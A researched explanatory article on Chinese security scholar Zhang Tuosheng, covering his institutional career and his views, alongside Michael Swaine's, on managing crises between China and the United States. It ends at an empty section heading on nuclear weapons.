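# Zhang Tuosheng: career and views on managing crises between China and the United States

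## Who is Zhang Tuosheng, and where has he worked?

Zhang Tuosheng (张沱生) is a Chinese security scholar and former army officer who has studied international crises for about three decades, especially those between China and the United States. From 1992 to 2021 he worked at the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies (CFISS), a research body in Beijing with close links to the Chinese army. He has since written as a researcher at Grandview Institution, a private think tank also in Beijing. He sits on the academic committee of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University. He also writes on China's relations with Japan and on the security of the Asia-Pacific.

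A good deal of his work is available in English. He produced a book of case studies, *Managing Sino-American Crises* (2006), with the American scholar Michael Swaine and Danielle Cohen. The English-language website China-US Focus lists ten of his articles from April 2023 to December 2025, on subjects from nuclear dialogue to the two Koreas. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington has translated two of his longer Chinese papers, and three specialists commented on them in 2022.

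In *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, by Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow, Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University describes Zhang as a frequent advocate of better security dialogues and confidence-building measures. These measures are agreed steps, such as advance notice of exercises, that make it harder to misread the other side. Wuthnow finds it encouraging that a Chinese scholar can publish such proposals, but he doubts that the army's top officers agree with them. Sungmin Cho, of a US defence institute in Hawaii, similarly reasons that people in China do discuss the idea, since the articles passed censorship, but that it remains unclear whether the leaders listen to academics. On this reading, Zhang's work is a better guide to what scholars can argue publicly in Beijing than to what the government will do.

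### Crisis management and unofficial talks

Crisis management means preventing a confrontation between states, or keeping one that has begun from becoming a war. The usual example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and the two governments negotiated their withdrawal. Zhang (2016) starts from that crisis in *国际危机管理实践中的经验教训* ("Lessons from the Practice of International Crisis Management"). He writes that both sides finally understood then that a war between great powers in the nuclear age would have no winner. In his view, crisis management can stop a crisis from running out of control and, when it goes well, create the conditions for a later settlement. It does not remove the underlying conflict of interests, and the two sides continue to compete fiercely while they practise it.

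According to the Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss*, China and the United States have had nine major political-military crises since 1949.

Zhang uses "crisis management" more broadly than most American readers will expect, and those who take it to mean calming things down will misunderstand part of what he recommends. Amanda Hsiao, then an analyst at the International Crisis Group, points out that a 2011 article by Zhang treats the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 and 1996 as a case of effective crisis management. China held exercises and fired missiles into waters near Taiwan's main ports, and Zhang thinks the United States came away with a better sense of how sensitive the Taiwan issue was. He calls this "fighting without breaking" (斗而不破).

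Cho also quotes Zhang as asking for exchanges between academics and between think tanks, alongside official ones. Specialists use the term Track II dialogue for unofficial talks between scholars, retired officials and retired officers of different countries. On 15 October 2025, for example, CISS held one with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank (CISS 2025). Researchers from both countries and a former head of the Chinese commerce ministry's academy discussed trade, India, and groupings such as BRICS.

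In a Track 1.5 dialogue, serving officials join unofficial experts, nominally in a private capacity. In *Founding President Wang Jisi Attends the Second China-U.S. Track 1.5 Dialogue*, Chen (2024) describes a meeting that the Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American organisation, jointly hosted in Beijing on 13 June 2024. Wang Jisi, a Peking University professor, spoke there. Liu Jianchao, the minister in charge of the International Department, gave the keynote, so the private capacity can evidently be little more than a formality.

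### From the army to CFISS

Zhang came to the subject through the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. CISS's *ZHANG Tuosheng* (2020) gives the fullest chronology. After 1979 he lectured at a PLA military college and was a research fellow at the Institute of Strategic Studies of the PLA's National Defense University. In 1986 he took a master's degree at the Central Party School, where the Communist Party trains its officials. IISS, Peking University's *ZHANG Tuosheng* (2016) adds that the degree was in modern Chinese history and dates the two PLA posts to between the late 1970s and the late 1980s. In the early 1990s he was deputy defence attaché in London, an embassy post that involves dealing with Britain's armed forces.

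He joined CFISS in 1992 and stayed for 29 years. He directed its research department, then its Center for Foreign Policy Studies, and later chaired its academic committee, holding the last two posts at once in 2016. According to the Peking University biography, he organised and coordinated the foundation's academic and policy research. The Asan Institute's notice of him also lists a fellowship at the Sejong Institute in South Korea, which he held at some point in these years.

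CFISS opened in June 1989 and described itself in its first brochure as independent and non-profit. Shambaugh, in *China's International Relations Think Tanks*, a survey that he published in *The China Quarterly* in 2002 after long dealings with these institutes, did not accept the description. He wrote that the foundation had from the start had strong ties to the Second Department of the PLA's General Staff, the army's intelligence department. Many of its staff were serving colonels or senior colonels, although it had taken care to put retired diplomats and civilians on its advisory council. Nor did it behave much like a foundation. It appeared to give no grants for research, and sought money from private companies by doing contract research for them; it also did research for the army and the Foreign Ministry. (Shambaugh calls it FISS, without the "China". It is a different body from the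 similarly named China Institute of International Strategic Studies, which he describes as entirely military.)

Shambaugh judged that CFISS had only marginal influence on policy despite its ties to the army. He thought it had not been very active in international exchanges in the preceding years, apart from its role as the Chinese partner in a Stanford and Harvard project on preventive defence. His account dates from late 2001, and the PLA has since reorganised its general staff, so the details of the foundation's connection to the army may well have changed. Menegazzi (2015), in *Chinese Military Think Tanks*, still placed the foundation among the most prominent defence think tanks, which usually reach top leaders through closed meetings and internal reports.

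Menegazzi also cautions that a colonel at such an institute need not be on active service. Many of the experts hold a military rank, she writes, but the great majority are academics who work for the army. Zhang's biographies give neither a rank nor the date he left the army, so it is unclear whether he still belonged to it when he arrived at CFISS. Cho and Wuthnow both class him as a civilian scholar. That may be right for the years in which he wrote the articles they discuss, but it leaves out his first career, when he taught at a PLA college and served as an attaché. That career has presumably given him better access to officers than most professors have.

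CFISS still holds talks with Americans. In October 2025 it met the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in Guizhou province for three days of off-the-record discussion among former officials and experts. The agenda included Taiwan, the South China Sea, cybersecurity and contacts between the two militaries.

### How far such bodies stand from the state

Like CFISS, other Chinese think tanks have state backing. Shambaugh held that China had no independent think tank on international relations, though some claimed to be independent. With one possible exception, each answered to a government ministry, a department of the Party's Central Committee or a department of the army. Their researchers advised officials. When they met foreigners, they also gathered information, sometimes delivered specific messages, and tested the other side's reaction to policy ideas, and Track II meetings were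 well suited to this work.

A later study, MERICS's *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, finds that the supervision has become tighter under Xi Jinping. MERICS, a research institute in Berlin, distinguishes "official" think tanks, which are units of Party or government organs, from "semi-official" ones, which belong to universities or other public institutions, and "civil" ones, which have no public parent body and must raise their own money. Under rules from 2017, even a civil think tank has a sponsor, either a government unit or a federation of social scientists, that reviews its political work, staffing and foreign exchanges. A think tank that loses its sponsor can lose its legal registration. MERICS adds that Chinese researchers must keep to official talking points when they speak to foreigners, including in Track 1.5 and Track II meetings.

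When Zhang repeats Beijing's position, outsiders cannot tell whether he believes it or is obliged to say it. Readers can learn more about his own views from his more specific proposals, especially those the government has not adopted.

Grandview Institution seems closest to the civil type of think tank, although MERICS does not discuss it. According to the directory On Think Tanks, Ren Libo founded it in 2013 and still leads it, and it operates for profit and is not affiliated with any other institution. It studies maritime strategy, border protection, counter-terrorism, and Chinese investment abroad, including the Belt and Road Initiative. It writes reports and recommendations for the central government and studies for local governments. It had five publications in 2024, compared with an average of 23 for the Chinese think tanks in the directory.

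Grandview also hosts talks on nuclear weapons and crises. In December 2025 it organised the third round of a U.S.-China Strategic Security and Stability Dialogue in Beijing with Inter Mediate, a British mediation group. The China-United States Exchange Foundation, or CUSEF (2025), supported the meeting. CUSEF did not name Zhang among the Chinese experts at that round, but he had taken part in the second round in April, as had Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Rose Gottemoeller, a former US arms control official.

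CISS is a university centre, so it fits the semi-official type. The former diplomat Fu Ying founded it on 7 November 2018, and among other things it runs unofficial talks on artificial intelligence with the Brookings Institution in Washington. According to the centre's own list of people, a deputy secretary of Tsinghua's Party committee heads its management committee, and the Party secretary of the School of Social Sciences is a member. The director, Da Wei, is a professor of international relations. Zhang sits on the eleven-member academic committee with the scholars Wang Jisi and Yan Xuetong, and Yao Yunzhu of the China Association of Military Science.

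He is one of the experts of CISS's China Forum as well, a programme that organises forums and dialogues.

### His present titles

Institutions are slow to update their pages, and the titles they give Zhang conflict.

| Title | Source | Date on the page |
|---|---|---|
| Senior fellow at CFISS, head of its Center for Foreign Policy Studies and chairman of its academic committee | IISS, Peking University | November 2016 |
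| At CFISS from 1992 to 2021 | CISS, academic committee profile | April 2020 |
| The same three CFISS posts as in 2016 | CISS, China Forum profile | February 2023 |
| Research fellow, CFISS | CISS, list of people | none |

Two publications from Peking University's Institute for Global Cooperation and Understanding (iGCU) differ on Zhang's position at CFISS. *ZHANG Tuosheng*, an undated profile, lists him as former director of the CFISS academic committee, while *Managing Security Risks in Northeast Asia Region, Resume China-Japan-ROK Trilateral Cooperation* (2024) still lists him as a senior research fellow at CFISS.

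The CISS academic committee profile is the best evidence that he left CFISS. It is dated April 2020, but CISS must have revised it later, since it gives 2021 as the end of his time at CFISS. *加强危机管理是当前中美、中日安全关系的首要任务* (Zhang, 2020), which puts crisis management first among the tasks in China's security relations with the United States and Japan, also lists him in its byline as the committee's former chairman. The journal issue is nominally from the second half of 2020, but the article refers to Mike Pompeo as a former US secretary of state, so someone was still working on the text after January 2021. The later pages that keep him at CFISS probably copied an old biography, unless he retains some honorary connection.

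Zhang Tuosheng is principal researcher at Grandview and a member of the CISS academic committee, according to the most recent source, his byline on *An Opportunity to Strengthen China-U.S. Crisis Management* (Zhang, 2025), which China-US Focus published on 2 December 2025. *The 2nd China-U.S. Strategic Security and Stability Dialogue Held* (CUSEF, 2025), from April 2025, gives his title as "Chief Researcher", very likely another translation of the same Chinese title, and adds that he directs Grandview's Northeast Asia Research Center.

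Two other titles are easy to give Zhang by mistake. The committee he is known to have chaired was at CFISS, and neither CUSEF nor China-US Focus describes him as chairman of Grandview's academic committee. CISS calls him a senior fellow, but it is referring to his position at CFISS's Center for Foreign Policy Studies and does not count him among its own research staff.

His remaining posts are advisory. The CISS profile lists him as a member of the council of the Chinese Arms Control and Disarmament Association and of the academic committee of an institute for peaceful development at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. At Peking University, he advises the Institute of International and Strategic Studies and sits on iGCU's academic committee. Older biographies, but not the CISS profile, also list him as a council member of the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, which Shambaugh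 describes as an arm of the Foreign Ministry, and a senior adviser to Pangoal, another Chinese think tank.

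## What did he and Michael Swaine learn from past crises?

Zhang's main work with American scholars on crises came from a joint project of CFISS and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where Michael Swaine was a senior associate. Chinese and American participants met in Beijing in February 2004 to discuss past crises, and the book *Managing Sino-American Crises* appeared in December 2006. Swaine also directed a crisis-prevention project with Iain Johnston of Harvard University for nearly two decades (Swaine 2024).

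*Stepping Back from the Brink* (2007), a press release from the publisher, the Carnegie Endowment, notes that some of the authors had taken part in the confrontations they wrote about. Dennis Blair, for example, commanded US forces in the Pacific when the two aircraft collided in 2001. The Carnegie Endowment's table of contents shows that the editors paired the case studies, with American and Chinese authors writing separately about the same events.

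| Events | American authors | Chinese author | Swaine's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean and Vietnam Wars | Allen Whiting | Zhang Baijia | Wars with elements of full crises |
| Taiwan Strait, 1954–55, 1958 and 1995–96 | Robert Suettinger | Niu Jun | Full crises |
| US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | Kurt Campbell and Richard Weitz | Wu Baiyi | Near crisis |
| Aircraft collision near Hainan, 2001 | Dennis Blair and David Bonfili | Zhang Tuosheng | Near crisis |

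The remaining chapters cover theory and compare the two countries, and Swaine wrote the introduction and conclusion. The pairing lets readers check one side's account against the other's. But Swaine notes in the introduction that Beijing considers its recent crises too sensitive for open study, which must have limited what Wu and Zhang could say about 1999 and 2001.

### How the book defines a crisis

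In *Understanding the Historical Record*, the book's opening chapter, Swaine follows the usual American definition of a political-military crisis, in which the parties' core interests are involved, time is short, and each side stands to gain or lose a great deal, possibly through war. In a full crisis, the parties believe there is a serious threat of military conflict. A near crisis involves the same conflict of interests and lack of time, but no realistic prospect of fighting. Swaine writes that most Chinese analysts think of a crisis much as Americans do. He rejects the popular idea that the Chinese word for crisis, *weiji*, combines "danger" with "opportunity", because the second character here means a critical moment.

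Like Zhang, Swaine does not expect crisis management to settle the underlying dispute. Leaders have to show resolve without provoking the other side, and offer concessions without looking weak. Swaine sets out eight principles for doing this. Governments should keep direct channels open and send specific signals, limit their aims, keep civilian control of their forces and escalate slowly, and avoid making the dispute ideological. They should also let some provocations pass, avoid ultimatums and leave the opponent a dignified way to back down, break large disputes into smaller ones, and think several moves ahead. For example, several specific demands are better than one vague one because the opponent can accept some and refuse others.

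Zhang attributes the list to Johnston, who traces it further back. According to Johnston's *The Evolution of Interstate Security Crisis-Management Theory and Practice in China* (2016), the project's participants drew mainly on the work of Hu Ping, a senior colonel in the PLA's General Staff Department, whose 1992 study CFISS had sponsored. Hu had taken most of his dos and don'ts from American books, and some in the PLA complained that he was too "Western". By 2007 both Carnegie and CFISS had accepted the eight principles, which is less surprising given the Chinese list's American roots.

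Johnston thinks the book has had an important effect on Chinese research, and that the project helped spread the principles inside China's security bureaucracies. He bases this on interviews with Chinese specialists and on the works they cite. He directed crisis-prevention work with Swaine, so he is not disinterested, but his evidence is better than the favourable line from *The China Quarterly* on the publisher's page for the book.

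The agreement has a large exception. Johnston cites Wang Yong of the PLA's National Defense University, who argues in a co-written work that the usual principles stop applying once a crisis threatens China's core interests. They say China must then use resolute methods, including force if necessary, though with restraint. Wang lists national unity and territorial integrity among the matters on which China cannot compromise. A crisis over Taiwan would involve both, so the principles may have little influence in the crisis where the two countries would need them most. Swaine sees a similar difficulty when a side wants to "win", because following most of the eight principles would then weaken its bargaining position.

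### The collision of April 2001

Zhang's own chapter deals with the EP-3, a US Navy aircraft that collects electronic signals. One was flying about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan on 1 April 2001. The introduction to *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* (Tang, 2009), a memoir by China's foreign minister at the time, places the aircraft inside China's exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea where a coastal state controls natural resources.

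Chinese fighters had intercepted such flights before. ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), from an American archive of diplomats' recollections, describes an encounter a few days earlier in which the Chinese pilot flew close enough to show the crew his e-mail address on a piece of paper. At 8:45 a.m. on 1 April, an alarm sounded at Lingshui air base on Hainan. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Last Flight of Wang Wei* (2001), Wang Wei and his wingman Zhao Yu took off and reached the American aircraft within fifteen minutes.

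Wang's fighter and the EP-3 then collided. The fighter fell into the sea, and searchers never found Wang. The American crew made an emergency landing at a Chinese military airfield on Hainan, where the PLA held all 24 for 11 days, according to The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* (2026).

American officials called Beijing repeatedly and got no answer at first. Swaine writes that many senior Chinese leaders were apparently in the countryside, planting trees for a holiday. The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part II* recounts that on 5 April officials in Washington were still struggling to communicate with their Chinese counterparts, and American diplomats on Hainan were having mixed success in seeing the crew.

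The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, and a Chinese assistant foreign minister, Zhou Wenzhong, negotiated a way out of the crisis, meeting about twice a day for several days. They agreed on a framework and then on a letter to Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan, the "letter of two sorries", which secured the crew's release. The US Defense Department took over only afterwards, to negotiate the return of the aircraft.

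According to Swaine's summary of the chapter, Zhang attributes China's slow response to a lack of adequate channels for emergencies. In an April 2011 essay, which CSIS has translated as *Research on China's Behavior in International Military Security Crises*, Zhang judges Beijing's handling of the collision fairly favourably. He writes that China's leaders had little experience of sudden incidents but acted reasonably fast, defended the country's sovereignty and dignity, and tried to protect the wider relationship with Washington. He accuses the United States of wrongful behaviour. In his view, the decision to deal with the people and the aircraft separately finally settled the matter, which is a clear example of breaking a large dispute into smaller ones. He considers the collision more complex and riskier than the embassy bombing, though less sudden and less serious as an event.

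Blair and Bonfili, again in Swaine's summary, point to pressures inside Washington. Officials there wanted to issue a statement quickly, before leaks and rumours reached the press and anyone could accuse them of a cover-up. Swaine adds that they were anxious to prevent comparisons with the Iranian hostage crisis, which could have damaged both relations with China and President George W. Bush. The American and Chinese explanations fit together quite well, because a government that feels it must speak publicly within hours cannot wait long for Beijing to call back.

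Zhang's explanation seems incomplete, though, because a channel helps little if one side chooses not to answer. After the embassy bombing in 1999, Chinese officials put off a conversation between Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin because they feared it would go badly. Wu Baiyi, whose chapter Swaine cites for this, says Washington wrongly took the delay as hostile. Some American observers also believe that in 2001 China's leaders had only the military's report of the collision and could not check it. If so, an earlier call might only have passed on the military's version.

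### Six lessons from 2016

Zhang drew broader conclusions in his 2016 paper for Peking University, first given as a talk at a NATO–Asia-Pacific dialogue on 16 September that year. It opens with the need for working channels and clear signals. Zhang calls the Cuban missile crisis the classic example, but he begins with the Korean War. Neither China nor the United States wanted to fight the other in 1950, but they had no direct channel. China warned several times that it might intervene. India's ambassador in Beijing passed on one message that China would not stand by if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the line between North and South Korea. Washington ignored the warnings, and the two countries fought for nearly three years.

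He contrasts this with Vietnam. In the mid-1960s the two governments still had no diplomatic relations, but China sent messages through Britain, and the Americans used regular talks between the two countries' ambassadors in Warsaw. China said it would not provoke a war, and would not send troops to South Vietnam if the Americans stayed south of the 17th parallel. American ground forces never crossed that line. Zhang credits this to both better communication and the memory of Korea.

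The book supports much of this but also gives reasons for doubt. Swaine confirms that senior American officials dismissed the 1950 warning partly because it was oral and indirect, and because they distrusted the ambassador, K. M. Panikkar. But Whiting finds that they had also convinced themselves that China was too busy rebuilding at home to take on a far stronger army. A direct line might not have changed their minds. Beijing also did not make its intentions as plain as it could have. Swaine writes that its leaders apparently avoided open military signals to keep the advantage of surprise, and Zhang records that Chinese forces crossed the Yalu River into Korea in secret. A government that may soon have to fight has good reason to hide its preparations, which makes the call for clear signals hard to follow.

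Crisis management over Vietnam was also only partly successful. According to Whiting, in early 1965 the Americans paid too little attention to the rules for their aircraft near North Vietnam, which arguably led to an unintended clash with Chinese fighters over Hainan.

Zhang's next lesson is that states need arrangements for managing crises. At home, they need procedures for making decisions, coordinating departments, supplying intelligence and guiding public opinion. With other countries, they need hotlines, envoys, rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and advance notice of major military activities. By 2016 he thought that China had made more progress with the United States than with Japan, and that its arrangements with other neighbours had long lagged.

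He then argues for preventing crises, because even one that governments bring under control can do lasting harm to their relations. His examples are China's 2010 and 2012 crises with Japan over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan calls the Senkakus. He also praises two memoranda between China and the United States, one on notifying each other of major military activities and one on safe conduct when their ships and aircraft meet.

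His fourth lesson is restraint, and it follows the project's principles almost item by item: limited aims and means, roughly symmetrical responses, no hasty ultimatums, a way out for both sides, and interests ahead of ideology. He also warns against the "commitment trap", in which leaders cannot retreat from a public threat without looking weak.

The last two lessons draw more on Chinese foreign policy. The first is that outside powers may sometimes have to intervene in a crisis, even militarily, but only with authority from the UN Security Council. Zhang condemns states and military organisations that bypassed the Council or went beyond its mandate, and names the wars in Iraq and Libya as the worst examples. This was a pointed criticism to make at a meeting with NATO, which had led the air campaign in Libya. He ends by arguing for cooperation among the great powers and through regional bodies,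 citing the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme and the temporary progress made in the six-party talks on North Korea.

### Has China become better at managing crises?

In the 2011 essay, Zhang argues that China has moved from military confrontation to crisis management. He counts ten Cold War conflicts and wars in which China took part or intervened. He says China simply chose force in five of them: its aid to the Vietnamese against France, the border clash with the Soviet Union in 1969, the battle for the Paracel Islands in 1974, the war with Vietnam in 1979, and the fighting in the Spratly Islands in 1988. In the other five, it combined force with efforts to limit the conflict: Korea, the two Taiwan crises of the 1950s, the war with India in 1962, and its support for North Vietnam against the United States.

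Zhang counts several crises after 1991 but no foreign military conflict up to the time of writing. He attributes this partly to better decision-making, which had passed from Mao alone to a collective leadership with more specialised advice. China also used diplomatic warnings more and military ones less, and gave more attention to international law and mutual concessions.

Swaine broadly agrees about the 1990s, judging that China mostly reacted to events and kept its demands limited and fairly flexible. Zhang's history of the earlier period is less reliable. He attributes the 1969 clash to mounting friction on the border, but according to Swaine, many American scholars believe that Mao started the fighting. Zhang's essay also calls the 1979 invasion of Vietnam a "self-defense counterattack", the official Chinese name.

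The count also depends on what Zhang calls management. He includes the Taiwan crisis of 1995 and 1996 among the successes, despite the missile firings, on the grounds that Chinese and American forces did not truly confront each other. By that standard, a government could make frequent military threats and still have a good record if the other side did not respond with force.

Another difficulty is that China's situation improved at the same time as its methods. Zhang himself says that by 2011 the country faced no major direct military threat and had better relations with its neighbours. There are too few cases to tell how much of the peace came from skill and how much from having less to fight about. In the commentary she wrote with colleagues, Amanda Hsiao points out that both conditions Zhang relies on, collective decision-making and a friendlier environment, had since begun to reverse.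 She therefore expected Beijing to be more confrontational in the near term.

In 2011 Zhang thought the chance of another Taiwan Strait crisis had fallen significantly. But Zhang (2024) writes in *Challenges Ahead in Crisis Management* that the visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, caused a crisis in August 2022 and led to the suspension of all communication.

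Johnston's findings suggest more progress in theory than in practice. He describes a large body of Chinese research that more or less accepts American principles, but also military doctrines and a strong nationalism that conflict with them, and institutions that were still underdeveloped in 2016. A collection of expert studies edited by Kamphausen (2023) finds that China and the United States still understand crises so differently that they could have trouble resolving one quickly. One difference, according to USIP's *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States*, is that China gives great weight to sovereignty, dignity and symbolic gestures, while the United States is more utilitarian and wants direct communication.

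This evidence supports a narrower claim than Zhang's. China fought less after the Cold War, and its specialists learned a good deal about crises, but it is doubtful how far its leaders would apply those lessons under pressure.

Zhang wanted China to go further and combine crisis management with conflict resolution and what he calls "opportunity management". Conflict resolution would remove the cause of a dispute or convince the parties that they could achieve their aims without a conflict. Opportunity management means cooperating wherever interests overlap, even while other disputes continue. He asks governments to give up worst-case thinking and not to rush to halt cooperation on major matters as a way of settling differences.

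That is a more distinctive proposal than another hotline, but it is hard to reconcile with Beijing's conduct. After Pelosi's visit, China cancelled three sets of defence talks with the United States, including one on dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. The essay is also inconsistent on this point. When Japan detained a Chinese fishing captain near the Diaoyu Islands in 2010, China suspended exchanges at vice-ministerial level and above, and Zhang seems to approve, describing this as a refusal to compromise.

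### Other unofficial dialogues

Besides the Carnegie project and the NATO meeting, Zhang attended the April 2025 round of the U.S.-China Strategic Security and Stability Dialogue, his clearest link to unofficial talks on nuclear weapons. The Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, also lists him for the Asan Beijing Forum and the Asan Plenum, which are conferences rather than two-sided negotiations.

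The Chinese specialists Johnston heard from did not expect unofficial talks to settle the disputes over Taiwan or the South China Sea. They hoped that each side would learn how much was at stake for the other and become more determined to avoid a confrontation. Some also suggested joint centres for reducing risk, or joint studies of past crises similar to the one Zhang and Swaine had produced in 2006.

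## How does he think China and the United States should manage crises now?

Zhang now writes mainly about avoiding the worst outcomes, but he was more hopeful soon after Xi Jinping came to power. *How To Construct A New U.S.-China Great Power Relationship* (Zhang, 2013) was the first of three articles he wrote for the Nautilus Institute, a research group in California. In it, he argued that the two countries could avoid the old pattern of war between a rising power and an established one. He pointed to their economic dependence on each other, nuclear deterrence, and more than 90 official dialogues. He also listed eight obstacles and noted that military exchanges had broken down six times since the Cold War. But he expected patient work to reduce the mistrust, and he wanted Beijing to set an example by staying out of arms races.

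By 2020 most of those dialogues had stalled. In his article that year for *China International Strategy Review*, Zhang writes that a complete economic break, an ideological confrontation or a military clash could start a new cold war. He thinks a military clash is the most likely trigger, so he gives priority to crisis management.

### Where he sees the danger

He ranks the Taiwan Strait first and sees two ways it could lead to war. One is an accident or misjudgement, since Chinese aircraft and ships had been circling the island for about three years and American warships were routinely sailing through the strait. The other, which he considers more dangerous, is that supporters of Taiwan's independence or their foreign backers cross the line set by China's Anti-Secession Law. China would then, he writes, have no choice but to use "non-peaceful means", including force. Crisis management offers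 little help in that case, because Zhang treats the decision to fight as one that others would impose on Beijing.

Zhang ranks the South China Sea second, after Taiwan. The United States sends warships there on "freedom of navigation operations" to challenge maritime claims it considers unlawful. Zhang counts four under Barack Obama in 2015 and 2016 and more than twenty under Donald Trump by the time he wrote. The PLA responded by tracking and driving off American ships and aircraft, and by holding more exercises and missile tests. In his 2024 paper for the Quincy Institute, Swaine also puts Taiwan first, but he thinks a clash over patrols and reconnaissance flights would be less likely to escalate than one over Taiwan, Korea or disputed islands, where leaders have less room to compromise.

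Zhang expects a new crisis to be harder to contain than those of 1995 to 2001. In those years, both governments valued the wider relationship enough to settle quickly. He argues that competition has outweighed cooperation since late 2017, so leaders have less to lose by holding firm and fewer working channels for backing down. The 2022 crisis over Pelosi's visit only partly supports his view, because the two governments stopped talking but their militaries did not fight.

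Relations with Japan worry him somewhat less. In the CSIS translation, he calls the risks with the United States "extremely" great and those with Japan "relatively" great. But he still thinks, as he did in 2016, that China and Japan are less prepared for a crisis than China and the United States. They had no direct military crisis during the Cold War, so neither government learned to manage one with the other. Their hotline opened in 2000, but neither side used it in the island crises of 2010 and 2012, even though the 2012 crisis brought them close to fighting. A liaison system for their ships and aircraft took ten years to negotiate and started only in 2018, without its planned defence hotline.

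He recommends a direct line between the leaders of China and Japan, rules for encounters modelled on the Sino-American ones, and a link between the two coast guards. He would also like a three-way security dialogue with the United States, which the three governments agreed to hold in 2009 but never did. He wants it because the United States and Japan are allies, so a crisis between China and one of them could quickly draw in the other.

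### The programme of December 2025

Xi and Trump spoke by phone three times in 2025 and then met in South Korea. Zhang saw this as an opportunity and published a three-part programme.

Zhang wanted Xi and Trump to exchange visits in 2026, and the two countries' foreign and defence ministers to resume regular contact. He concedes that the existing hotlines have not been effective in crises. He wants both countries to use them more often, arrange calls faster, and answer them before and during a crisis as well as in quiet periods.

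The second part concerns official talks. Zhang would keep the two main working-level defence channels, which are the annual consultations on military safety at sea and the defence policy talks, and concentrate on four others:

- a dialogue between the two joint staffs, the bodies that plan and direct military operations;
- 2+2 talks, attended by both countries' foreign and defence ministries, on security in the Asia-Pacific;
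- 2+2 talks on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons;
- 2+2 talks on strategic stability, which would also take in cybersecurity and space.

Zhang cares more about whether such talks continue than about how many there are. The joint staff dialogue, for example, met once, in 2017. China postponed the second meeting in September 2018, after the United States imposed sanctions on the PLA's equipment department and its head, and the two sides had not rescheduled it when Zhang wrote his 2020 article.

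In the third part, he proposes confidence-building measures. He says China and the United States should improve the two memoranda he praised in 2016, on safe encounters and on notice of major military activities. They should also notify each other of ballistic missile launches, issue a joint statement on nuclear fail-safes (safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launch), and agree not to use nuclear weapons first. To avoid being drawn into other countries' quarrels, China could reaffirm that it will never use force to settle disputes with its neighbours, and the United States could declare its alliances purely defensive.

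The pledge about neighbours would reassure them more if China were not already using ships to press its claims against the Philippines and Japan. It would presumably not cover Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China.

Zhang's later programme leaves out two practical ideas from 2020. He suggested hotlines between the regional military commands that would face each other. He also proposed a joint working group to share information about risks, prepare contingency plans, and review each incident afterwards. These would probably help more in the first hours after a collision than another annual dialogue.

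### Who causes the crises?

Zhang writes that China cannot accept an American approach of "first creating a crisis or risk and then demanding crisis management", and he gives Pelosi's visit as the example. He made a milder version of this criticism in 2020, when he observed that the US military kept offering to improve crisis communication while the US government put nearly maximum pressure on China. He therefore wants the two countries to agree on a definition of crisis management that covers both preventing crises and controlling escalation, with prevention the more important.

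The complaint has some force, because better communication makes risky behaviour safer, and a government that objects to the behaviour may not want it made safer. Swaine reports that many Chinese officials see American proposals as guardrails that would let the United States continue its patrols and its support for Taiwan.

Americans can reply that China tends to close channels just when both sides need them, and much of the evidence is in Zhang's own articles. The two militaries held their first nuclear dialogue in 2008, but China then discontinued it over arms sales to Taiwan. China also postponed the joint staff talks in 2018, well before the cancellations that followed Pelosi's visit. Each time, it responded to a policy it disliked by suspending contacts that could have reduced the risk of war. China also asks a lot of Washington on prevention, since the "causes" it wants to discuss include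 American reconnaissance flights and support for allies. According to Swaine, American officials accept that prevention matters but do not want every meeting to become an argument about basic policy.

There is a similar dispute about the hotlines. American officials tend to take Chinese silence in a crisis as hostile, as they did in 1999. Swaine concludes instead that Chinese leaders will not reply until they have agreed on what caused the incident, what line to take and how they want the crisis to end. He makes this argument in a later crisis manual, the Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, which is current to August 2026. The manual draws on simulations from his long project with Johnston. CFISS led the Chinese side, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency and Pacific Command paid for the work.

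If so, Zhang's proposal for quicker calls would shorten the time needed to book a call, but the leadership would still need time to decide what to say. Swaine advises Americans against pressing for an early conversation between the presidents, because a Chinese leader who has not settled his position may take a harder one than he needs to. He adds that Beijing now reportedly emphasizes early contact more, and that its civilian leaders can probably watch live video from the scene, so the wait may be shorter than it was in 2001.

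A working line of communication does not ensure that the two sides understand each other. In one simulation that Swaine describes, the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from the centre of a crisis to calm things down. To the Americans' complete surprise, the Chinese team took this as preparation for an attack, because the carrier was moving out of range of Chinese missiles while its aircraft could still reach the area.

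This example also counts against Zhang's 2020 claim that each side's "bottom line" on Taiwan and Korea is fairly clear and that the main thing is never to challenge it. In his manual, Swaine advises both governments not to assume that their own limits are clear to the other.

Swaine proposes two linked sets of talks to get past the disagreement over crisis prevention. Senior officials would discuss the policies that cause crises, while lower-level defence and foreign-ministry officials would work on controlling the crises themselves. This looks more practical than Zhang's demand for a shared definition because the lower-level group could make progress while the senior group was deadlocked, although Beijing could still suspend both sets of talks.

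Zhang and Swaine agree on much else. Both want links between operational commands and a joint crisis working group with nearly the same duties, though Swaine would staff the group with former officials and scholars, while Zhang would put it under the foreign and defence ministries. Swaine has apparently lowered his expectations since 2024, when he called for a manual that both governments would share, with a glossary of the terms each uses in a crisis. The later manual is for American officials, and he suggests that Washington adopt several of the measures alone if Beijing will not join.

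### Nuclear weapons and mutual vulnerability

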